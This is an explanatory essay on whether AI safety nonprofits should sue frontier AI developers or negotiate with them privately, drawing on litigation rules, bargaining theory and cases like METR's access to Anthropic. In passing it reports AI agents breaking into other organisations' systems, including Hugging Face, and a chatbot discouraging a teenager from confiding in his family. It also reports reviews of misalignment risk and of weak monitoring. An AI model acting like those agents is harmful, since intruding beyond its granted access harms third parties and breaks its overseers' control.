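# When AI safety groups should sue AI developers and when they should negotiate privately

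## What a safety group is choosing between

A safety group is a nonprofit that works to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A few AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, make most of the decisions it cares about, so its board has to decide how to deal with them. Groups with similar fears have taken opposite approaches. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Other groups test those companies' models, comment on their safety plans and press their staff in private meetings.

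Impact litigation is a lawsuit that its backers choose because it could change a law, an industry or public policy. A family's lawsuit seeking compensation from a chatbot company is ordinarily not impact litigation, but it is if the lawyers picked the case because a ruling would affect every chatbot company. Quiet negotiation means dealing privately with a company, through advice, joint work or talks, without public pressure or legal action.

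The main difference between negotiating and suing is that a developer can end a private conversation or ignore good advice without legal consequences, but has to answer a legal claim once a judge lets it go forward, under oath if necessary. To sue, though, the group has to show that the company's reckless risk-taking breaks an existing law, which is hard. The group will probably also lose its private talks with the developer, since a company's lawyers usually tell staff to stop talking to anyone who is suing.

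### Steps between talking and suing

A safety group can do a good deal without suing or negotiating. For example, it can research a company through public records, which requires neither a plaintiff nor the company's consent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a US legal nonprofit, says it files public records requests under federal and state freedom-of-information laws. It also went through the corporate filings of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and found that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit), despite what xAI had told the public and at least one court.

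A group can also write to an attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, who can sue for the public and supervises charities. Public Citizen, a consumer group that joined the November 2026 suit, had earlier urged California's attorney general at least twice to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status, as it announced in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. An attorney general can often demand documents before suing and, in most public-protection cases, does not have to show a personal injury. But the attorney general decides what to ask for and when to settle, and may do nothing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

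Employees know things that outsiders cannot learn by asking. LASST runs a fund that pays the legal costs of insiders who raise concerns about AI safety, including the cost of fighting retaliation, but not their living expenses. Whistleblowers can apply before they disclose anything, according to *LASST*, AIWI's guide for whistleblowers.

A group can also file an amicus brief, a written argument in a case to which it is not a party. It doesn't need a plaintiff, and the work takes weeks rather than the years a lawsuit takes. But the parties decide which points to contest, and the judge may ignore the brief. LASST helped the advocacy group Encode write one in Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. LASST credits that brief with turning OpenAI's restructuring into a public question about AI safety. LASST has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible.

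Some statutes, mostly environmental ones, also require a pause before a lawsuit. They allow "citizen suits", in which private people enforce the law in the government's place. The plaintiff must notify the government in advance, and the government can stop the suit by pursuing the case well enough itself, as Fortune (2026) explained. Under the main US pollution laws, the notice period is usually sixty days, and in practice it is a last chance to talk before suing.

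A group need not take these steps in order. It can advise one developer while filing a brief against another, although the first developer will probably learn about the brief.

### How a lawsuit unfolds

A US civil case starts when the plaintiff files a complaint, which describes what allegedly happened, which law the defendant allegedly broke and what the plaintiff wants the court to do about it. Filing costs a few hundred dollars, and almost everything afterwards costs far more.

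The plaintiff needs standing, the right to bring this particular case, which usually means showing an injury of its own. Fear for humanity is not enough in federal court, and even a personal injury may not be enough if a court could not repair it. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that twenty-one young people could not sue over climate change because judges had no power to order the remedy they wanted. In *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers who work on extinction risks, Bliss (2024) contrasts that result with German and Dutch climate rulings in the plaintiffs' favor. Nonprofits often cite lost staff time and money as their injury. The plaintiffs in the November 2026 suit say they had to divert resources from other work. State courts set their own standing rules, and some are looser than the federal ones.

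The defendant normally first files a motion to dismiss (in California's state courts, a demurrer), arguing that the case should end even if every fact in the complaint is true, perhaps because no law forbids the conduct or because the plaintiff lacks standing. The judge decides from the written filings, typically four months to a year after the case is filed. This is the most dangerous stage for a novel claim, but it can also bring the first real gain. In the autumn of 2024 a public-interest law group sued on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes hers as the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims against Character.AI proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

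Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, because it came from a trial judge. Appeals courts set binding precedent, but only for the courts beneath them. Lawyers still cite a trial judge's reasoning when few other judges have ruled on the question, which is why LASST tracks cases like Garcia's.

A plaintiff who cannot wait for the case to end can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it while the case goes on. The judge asks above all whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether, in the meantime, it would suffer harm that money could not repair. A ruling may take weeks or many months. Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June 2026, asked in September for an order barring it from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit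 With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI's own system had hacked another AI company in July, which gave it other reasons to stop.

Developers ask for injunctions too. xAI asked a federal court to suspend a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The judge refused and xAI appealed. LASST, with 28 scholars and civil society groups, then filed an amicus brief supporting the refusal, according to *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page from the privacy group S.T.O.P.

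If the case survives the motion to dismiss, it moves to discovery, in which each side can force the other to hand over documents and testimony. Discovery commonly takes a year or more, and longer with several large defendants. A group that wants to know what a developer understood about its models' dangers may value this stage more than the verdict. But judges usually let companies mark documents as confidential, so the group's lawyers may read things that the group cannot publish. The developer can also ask for the group's emails, perhaps including those with its funders and with friendly staff inside the company.

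Only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial, and getting there takes around three years from filing. An appeal adds about a year, often more. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a final judgment about a particular model will probably come after the company has retired it. Orders about how a company develops models in general would stay relevant longer, but judges are more reluctant to issue them.

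The remedies available to a winning plaintiff depend on the law it sued under. Damages compensate for harm already done, states can often collect penalties, and a permanent injunction governs future conduct. Under California's unfair competition law, the basis of the November 2026 suit, private plaintiffs can win an injunction and the return of lost money, but not damages.

Many cases end earlier in a settlement, where the plaintiff drops the claim in return for money or promises. Garcia's case settled in January 2026, about fifteen months after filing. A settlement sets no precedent, and the parties may keep its terms secret. It can also create a conflict between the client's interests and the movement's. Bliss describes the long-standing worry that lawyers who want to change society will put the wider effect of a case ahead of their client's remedy. The client may also sensibly accept an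 offer that ends a case the movement wanted to see through. Settlement talks are a private negotiation too, but the company cannot simply walk away from the case.

### How the groups and the companies grew close

Safety groups dealt privately with AI developers for many years before they sued them, largely because both sides came out of the same small circle of people. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the links. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano led OpenAI's safety team at different times. Amodei left to start Anthropic, and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that incubated an organisation to evaluate the companies' models.

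Access and money kept safety groups close to AI developers. Anyone who wants to study how the best models fail needs access to them, which the companies control. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest grantmaker, had given about $330 million by 2023 and made a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say that grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so raised the risk. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have secured some influence over how OpenAI treated safety. The argument about the money is reasonable, but it is much harder to judge whether the influence was worth having, and the same doubt applies to most private arrangements with developers.

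Lawyers came late to AI safety. Bliss spent five months in 2021 and 2022 observing the Legal Priorities Project, a research group concerned with extinction risks and future generations, and interviewed 53 people in and around it. Some recalled that until recently the prevailing view among like-minded lawyers had been that "litigation is useless, law is useless". Law students were told to take well-paid jobs and give the money away. The Project at first saw more legal openings on engineered pandemics than on AI, and shifted to AI as openings appeared there. It is now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which does research and gives advice. Its circle remains mixed, with some graduates in senior roles at leading AI companies, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*.

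LASST, by contrast, was founded to use litigation experience against global catastrophic risks. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, had been a commercial litigator for over fifteen years before becoming general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity in the effective altruism movement, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He wrote on the funding site Manifund that he left in December 2023 to set up such a group, and LASST followed in 2024. It covers biotechnology as well as AI, and has organised virologists and epidemiologists to file briefs against dangerous pathogen research. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), a notice for a talk by Whitmer, calls LASST the first impact-litigation nonprofit devoted to safe AI. That may be right, though for its first two years LASST's public record on AI consisted mostly of letters, briefs and research.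 By November 2026 Whitmer was among the lawyers on Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the suit against the five developers.

### What a board has to settle

A board considering a lawsuit has several questions to answer, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones pointless.

1. What can private talks still deliver? A suit will probably end them, so the board should know whether the developer has ever changed a decision because the group asked.
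2. Is there a legal claim, a plaintiff with standing and a court that can hear the case? Without all of these the group has only the steps short of suing.
3. What could the group gain without a verdict, given how few cases reach one?
4. Is this the right moment? A weak case that arrives early can produce a precedent that blocks stronger ones.
5. How might the suit leave the cause worse off, even if the group wins?
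6. Who will pay for several years of litigation, and would any current funder object?
7. Which other routes can the group or its allies pursue at the same time, and who should take which?

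## Working out what private talks can deliver

The best reason to talk privately is that people who work at an AI developer know things about its models that no outsider can learn from public records, and they will sometimes tell a safety group they trust. A researcher who meets a company's safety team every few weeks may hear about a worrying test result long before the company publishes it, if it ever does, and can suggest a fix while the engineers still have time to make one. A lawsuit filed that day would probably still be awaiting a ruling on a motion to dismiss when the company replaced the model.

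Many employees of AI companies want much of what safety groups want. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A safety group on good terms with such employees can give them arguments to use in internal meetings. A lawsuit makes that harder, partly because of the company's lawyers and partly because colleagues may start to treat these employees as friends of the plaintiff.

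Effective altruists, who supply much of the money and staff in AI safety, argued about this online in 2023, after an organiser proposed paying for artists' legal action against developers. One critic replied that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic insiders, make safety advocates seem to be acting in bad faith, and most likely do the companies little harm. The organiser answered that years of friendly relations had helped the companies build and sell bigger models, and that groups afraid to cross a company's leaders had in effect accepted that the leaders held the power. The organiser also pointed out that animal welfare groups draft binding commitments for companies to sign, and increase public pressure while they talk to managers. The critic partly agreed, saying that private influence had made sense while the public took little interest in AI risk, but that it hadn't worked by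 itself and the movement now needed public pressure too.

The early help that safety advocates gave to DeepMind and OpenAI supports the organiser's argument up to a point. But it is much less clear that a tougher approach would have gone better, because nobody had much of a legal claim against a young AI company that had not yet sold anything. The remark about power matters more to a board today, because people can now sue over products and injuries, and there are laws to sue under.

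### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Most divorcing couples settle without asking a judge to decide who gets the house. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, a 1979 paper by the legal scholars Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, argues that what each spouse will settle for depends on what each expects a judge to order. The same reasoning applies to a company and a nonprofit negotiating privately.

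In an invented example, a group has a one-in-five chance of winning its claim. A win would cost the company $50 million and be worth as much to the group. Legal fees would be $5 million for the company and $2 million for the group, whoever wins.

- The company expects to lose 0.2 × 50 + 5 = $15 million by fighting, so any concession that costs it less than that is a bargain.
- The group expects to gain 0.2 × 50 − 2 = $8 million by suing, so it should accept any offer worth more than that.

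Anything between $8 million and $15 million leaves both sides better off than a trial. The gap of $7 million is the sum of the two legal bills, which is what a settlement saves. Small changes to the example alter the outcome a lot (all amounts in millions of dollars, and all invented):

| Situation | Most the company should concede | Least the group should accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides put the group's chance at 20% | 15 | 8 | A deal between 8 and 15 |
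| The group puts its chance at 40%, the company at 20% | 15 | 18 | No deal |
| Both put the chance at 2% | 6 | Below zero | The threat is empty |
| Both say 20%, but suing would cost the group access worth 6 to it | 15 | 2 | A deal between 2 and 15 |

In the second case, the group's optimism prevents a deal. With these costs, the two sides can settle only if the group's estimate of its chances of winning is no more than 14 percentage points above the company's. In the third case, the company would still rather pay something than go to court, but suing would leave the group $1 million worse off on average. A company that knows this has no reason to pay, so the group can rely only on the company's goodwill.

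Safety groups should worry most about the last row. A group that values its meetings with a developer has more to lose by suing, so it should be willing to settle for less, and the developer can probably tell. If the access were worth more than $8 million to the group, its threat to sue would not be credible even with a decent claim. So the organiser in the online debate was right that dependence on access weakens a group's bargaining position, although that doesn't mean the access is worthless.

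The model is crude. No board knows its chances in court this precisely, and a company may spend $5 million fighting a $1 million claim to discourage the next plaintiff. A company may also concede because it fears bad publicity, a new law or the loss of staff. But how hard companies bargain does seem to depend on what a court might do. The tobacco industry, for example, opened secret talks in 1997 with dozens of state lawsuits pending.

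A demand to pause AI development is much harder to settle in this way than a demand for money. If the company pays $11 million instead of $15 million, the group is only $4 million worse off. But half a pause may be worth far less than half of a whole one, because rivals keep going and the company's own researchers carry on with whatever the pause leaves out. A developer that stopped alone for six months could also lose customers, staff and its lead, which might cost it billions of dollars. A 20% chance of losing $50 million would not come close to justifying that, so the group would need a suit in which a judge might actually order the pause. A pause is also harder to check than a single payment, because the company has to keep it up for months, mostly out of the group's sight, while the reward for breaking it grows.

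Some other demands are easier to meet in part, so talks are more likely to succeed on them. A company can give outside testers more or less access, report incidents sooner or later, and spend more or less on protecting its model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

### Two environmental bargains

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had become known for its lawsuits, but in August 1990 it signed an agreement with McDonald's to study the chain's waste. EDF took no money from the company. McDonald's could not use EDF's name in its marketing without permission, either side could leave, and each could publish its own findings if they disagreed. EDF's staff worked in a restaurant to see where the waste came from.

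In November, before the joint task force had finished, McDonald's announced it would replace its foam hamburger boxes with paper-based wrapping. The task force's 1991 report listed 42 measures. EDF later calculated that over ten years the chain had cut more than 300 million pounds of packaging and reduced restaurant waste by about 30%. EDF has a stake in those figures, but nobody seriously disputes that McDonald's stopped using the foam boxes.

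It's hard to say how much of this the talks achieved, because McDonald's was under attack at the same time. Lois Gibbs, who had led the residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood built on a chemical dump, ran a campaign called McToxics through her group, the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste. Supporters picketed restaurants and mailed used boxes back to the company, and some cities banned foam food packaging. Most likely, the campaigners made foam embarrassing and EDF gave the company a respectable way to drop it. McDonald's might have chosen to recycle foam if it had faced only the protesters, and it might never have talked to EDF without them.

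The change was also cheap, and McDonald's sold just as many hamburgers wrapped in paper. Asking an AI developer to report incidents or let in outside testers is roughly similar, but asking it to stop training better models is more like asking McDonald's to sell fewer hamburgers.

The US Climate Action Partnership had a much bigger goal, a national limit on greenhouse gases with permits that companies could trade. Ten large companies, including General Electric, Duke Energy and BP's American arm, joined EDF and three other environmental groups in calling for it in January 2007. They negotiated a detailed plan, which House Democrats drew on for a bill. To keep industry's support, the bill gave away most of the permits in the early years. It passed the House in June 2009, 219 to 212. BP, Caterpillar and ConocoPhillips left the partnership in February 2010, and that July Senate leaders gave up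 on a climate bill without holding a vote.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed the environmental groups' strategy in *Naming the Problem* (2013). She argued that they had bargained with executives in Washington while Republican voters and politicians were turning hard against climate action, and that they had built no organised support in the states whose senators they needed. She contrasted them with the campaigners for Barack Obama's health reform, who had built a national network and got their law in 2010. Joe Romm, a climate writer, replied that she had let the White House off too lightly, since Obama pushed less hard for the bill than for health care, and that almost any climate bill would have struggled in a Senate where opponents could block it with forty-one votes. Defenders of the partnership can add that no other strategy had got a limit on greenhouse gases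 through either house.

Both accounts are plausible, and the failure had more than one cause. It seems hard to deny that the companies could leave at any time, and did so once the deal looked shaky. The environmental groups had meanwhile endorsed concessions that they could not easily take back.

A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have set some national rules for developers and overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A safety group that helps write such a bill in private should decide beforehand what would make it publicly oppose the final version.

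### Promises that nobody could enforce

AI developers have made many safety promises without the threat of a lawsuit, so their record shows how well they keep voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect their model weights and share information about risks, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen of the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 52% overall and only 17% on protecting model weights. OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83%. The grades are based on what companies disclosed, so a low grade may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, which is not much better for an outsider relying on the promise.

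In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. People familiar with the team told reporters that it was never given anything close to that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

Anthropic made a more specific promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode included this in a list of nine complaints, along with the company's spending on speeding up AI research and a second, weaker safety framework that places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in October, in a response that Mowshowitz reproduces. He defended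 the change as necessary for flexibility and accepted that some other items on the list had been mistakes. He also listed safety steps that had cost the company money, such as supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, filtering aggressively for biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Those steps seem real, and some were probably expensive. But Anthropic took each of them voluntarily, and it withdrew the one promise that could have obliged it to stop. A group deciding how much to rely on talks should expect other developers, too, to keep the promises that are easy to meet or that their leaders believe in anyway, and to rewrite the ones that would put them behind a competitor.

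### What access gave METR

The strongest evidence for private talks comes from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that has probably gained more access to developers than any other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally.

Access has let METR dispute a company's claim using evidence from the company's own files. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It gave METR non-public material, and METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support the claim. By May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the private exchange appears to have changed at least the report.

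It also turned up a case that Anthropic had missed. In July the company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company's staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had skipped. The company then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's staff looked harder because an outsider was going to look too, and METR did not have to threaten anybody.

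METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is a more mixed case. Anthropic had already raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It had also admitted to an eleven-month gap in a safety filter, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept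 out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Without METR's access, nobody outside the company would have known that the withheld material made things look worse. But readers could not see the examples and had to take METR's word for it.

The terms have since improved on access but not on redaction. From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and had no veto over their published risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026), in *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access*, a Japanese news report. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and used it heavily. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found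 most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is respectable but will apply to most of the evidence that matters.

Critics doubt that any of this restrains a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies' employees, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, because the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is too young to have settled standards for an auditor to apply.

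METR can't make Anthropic do anything, and a company that wants to look careful benefits from METR's approval. But METR has used what it learned to help people who do have power. In September its president told a US Senate subcommittee what METR knew about OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A group that had sued OpenAI that summer would probably have got no cooperation from the company, and would still have been waiting for documents.

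### A six-week delay

In November 2026 a developer did something close to what safety groups had been asking for. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

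The six-week delay probably reduces the danger only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic put off one training run and continued its other research.

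Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. If the company kept doing this, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not an independent check. They attribute the modest delay to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had written of buying. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer grossly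 inadequate.

The delay has some value, because a company that has once put off a training run for safety reasons can do it again for longer, and its staff now know how. But the delay is only a small part of a full pause, and it is worth much less than a proportional share of one.

There is also no public sign that a safety group's private request caused Anthropic's delay. Amodei said that the company acted on its own initiative and that no incident had prompted the delay. By then the employees' statement was four months old, several companies' agents had broken into other people's systems, and the nonprofits had filed their lawsuit that same month, so there were several kinds of pressure at once. OpenAI's slowdown is easier to explain, because the company announced it in August, a month after its own agent hacked Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Insiders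 who had been talking to safety groups for years may have made both companies more willing to act. Nobody outside the companies can measure that effect, so a group can easily credit its own meetings.

### When talks have stopped working

The simplest precaution is for the group to write down, before the first meeting, which decision it wants the company to change and by when. Without such a note, almost any series of friendly conversations will feel productive. If a year passes and the group cannot name a decision that went differently because it asked, it has at best received information. That may still be worth having, provided the company does not tell journalists the same things a week later.

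A group can also judge private talks by changes in who attends. Safety staff who can alter a training plan are worth meeting. If they leave, or the company starts sending policy and communications staff instead, the talks have probably become public relations and no longer influence the company's decisions. The sign is clearer when a company loses its safety team altogether, as OpenAI did.

A board should also compare what a company says in private talks with what it does elsewhere. A developer that privately agrees that outside testing should be compulsory, then lobbies against a bill requiring it, is using the talks to keep the group quiet. The same is true of a company that rewrites a promise shortly before it would have to act on it. Removing trade secrets from a report is normal, but if a company removes conclusions, or won't let the group disclose that anything was removed, the group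 can no longer tell the public what it knows. METR insisted on the right to disclose redactions, and EDF on the right to publish its own findings, and a group that cannot get similar terms should ask why.

The hardest sign to notice is in the group itself, when staff tone down a public comment or decide not to sign a letter because they have a meeting with the company next week. In terms of the settlement example, they have started to give up the freedom to criticize that made them worth talking to, in exchange for access. It helps if a board member who has no contact with the company reads the group's statements before and after such meetings.

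None of these signs means that the group should sue at once, since it can also publish, write to an attorney general or help a legislator. But legal claims can expire during the talks. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, a plaintiff generally has four years to file. A group that may have a claim can ask the company to keep the relevant documents and to sign a tolling agreement, a contract that stops the time limit from running during the talks. A company negotiating in earnest loses little by agreeing.

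## Finding a claim, a plaintiff and a court

No US law directly forbids a company from taking a small risk of killing everybody. A group that wants to sue over such a risk has to use a law that legislators or judges made for another problem, such as defective products, false advertising or hacking. Each of these laws limits who may sue and what a judge can order. The choice of court also matters, because a federal judge may have to dismiss a case that a state judge would hear.

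### Why fear of future harm usually fails in federal court

A plaintiff in federal court has to show that it has suffered an injury or soon will, that the defendant is the cause, and that a court order would help. The climate plaintiffs in *Juliana* failed on the last requirement, but people who fear an AI catastrophe usually can't show an injury, because nothing has happened to them yet.

The Supreme Court set out its strictest version of this rule in a case about surveillance. Amnesty International, with a group of lawyers, journalists and other human rights organisations, challenged a 2008 law that let the US government monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They often spoke to the kind of people whom the government would want to monitor. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) the Court ruled against them by five votes to four, because a threatened injury must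 be "certainly impending". Theirs depended on five guesses:

1. The government would target the people they talked to.
2. It would use this law to do so, although it had others.
3. The special court that supervises surveillance would approve.
4. The interception would work.
5. It would pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of happening, independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 17%. A forecast of AI catastrophe also depends on a series of steps: the developer must keep building stronger models, one of them must pursue goals that nobody intended, the safeguards must fail to detect this, and the model must escape and harm this particular plaintiff.

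Some of the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had already spent money on precautions, such as flying abroad for conversations they no longer felt safe having by phone. The Court held that people cannot create standing by paying for precautions against a harm that may never happen. By the same reasoning, a nonprofit lacks standing if its only injury is the cost of preparing for an AI disaster.

The Court has also recognized a slightly easier test. It accepted in a footnote that a "substantial risk" of harm had sometimes been enough, and in a 2014 case it treated this as an alternative to the stricter test. A safety group could then cite the 2023 statement, signed by both Altman and Amodei, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A judge would still want to know roughly when the harm would come, and how stopping one company would prevent it while its rivals carried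 on. The argument is worth including in a complaint that has another basis for standing, but a board should not pay for a lawsuit that depends on it.

Proof of a particular event helps much more than a forecast. A little over three months after the *Clapper* ruling, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about government surveillance. The leaks came too late for Amnesty, but in 2015 a federal appeals court let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge a different program because a leaked order showed that the government was collecting records from the group's phone company. A documented AI incident with a known victim could help a lawsuit in the same way.

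Advocacy groups used to be able to establish standing to sue more easily. In 1982 the Supreme Court let a fair-housing group in Virginia sue a landlord who had lied to a Black tester about vacant apartments, because the lies had interfered with the group's work of helping people find homes. Lower courts applied this ruling generously for decades, and nonprofits learned to plead that they had diverted staff time to respond to the defendant's conduct. The Court cut this back in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration for loosening its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, and the associations pointed to what they had spent on studies, petitions and public education. The Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to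 gather information and campaign against something it dislikes.

Most safety groups do this sort of work. To sue in federal court on their own behalf, they would need to show that a developer damaged something of theirs, for instance by letting an AI agent break into their servers. A group with members can also sue on behalf of an injured member, but many AI safety groups have staff and donors rather than members.

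State courts do not have to follow federal standing rules. If a plaintiff brings a state-law claim in state court and the company moves the case to federal court, a federal judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks standing normally has to send the case back rather than dismiss it.

### Families who sue over a death

A parent whose child has died has standing to sue. Wrongful-death laws let close relatives or the estate bring a claim, and people injured by a product can sue for themselves. Plaintiffs must prove that the company was careless, or that the product had a dangerous design or lacked a proper warning, and that this caused the injury or death. A court can award compensation and, for especially bad conduct, punitive damages.

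Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* queen on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. The company had advertised "AI that feels alive", according to *Policy in Action*, a page by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised his mother's lawyers. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

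The companies argued that the app was a service rather than a product, so product liability law did not apply, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest continue. She decided that product liability law covered faults in the app's design, such as failing to check users' ages, but not the ideas expressed in a conversation. She also let the claims against Google proceed and kept the founders in the case for the time being. The Center overstated this decision when it wrote that it "pierced the corporate veil", which means holding people personally liable for what their company did. Conway had not yet decided that anyone was liable.

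In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without publishing the terms. No jury has considered whether the app's design caused Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. The chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which also advised his parents' lawyers. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, seeking damages and a court order requiring changes such as age checks. Two months later they added the more serious accusation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened ChatGPT's rules on discussing self-harm. If they prove it, punitive damages become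 much more likely.

OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. The case had apparently not reached trial by October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by then Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the case, had filed more than a dozen suits against OpenAI with other lawyers, and that California's courts had grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding. Grouping spares the plaintiffs from arguing the same points repeatedly, but any one family may wait longer for a trial.

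Both companies changed their products after these suits. But the families were not the only people pressing them.

| Change | When | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI added a link to a suicide hotline and stricter settings for minors | October 2024, the day Garcia sued | Heavy news coverage of Sewell's death |
| Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls | December 2024 | A second family's suit that week, and an inquiry by the Texas attorney general |
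| OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, then added parental controls | August and September 2025, starting the day the Raines sued | Warnings from attorneys general, a Senate hearing, and an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to hand over information |
| Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s | Announced October 2025 | The FTC order, a new California law on companion chatbots, and a Senate bill to ban them for minors |

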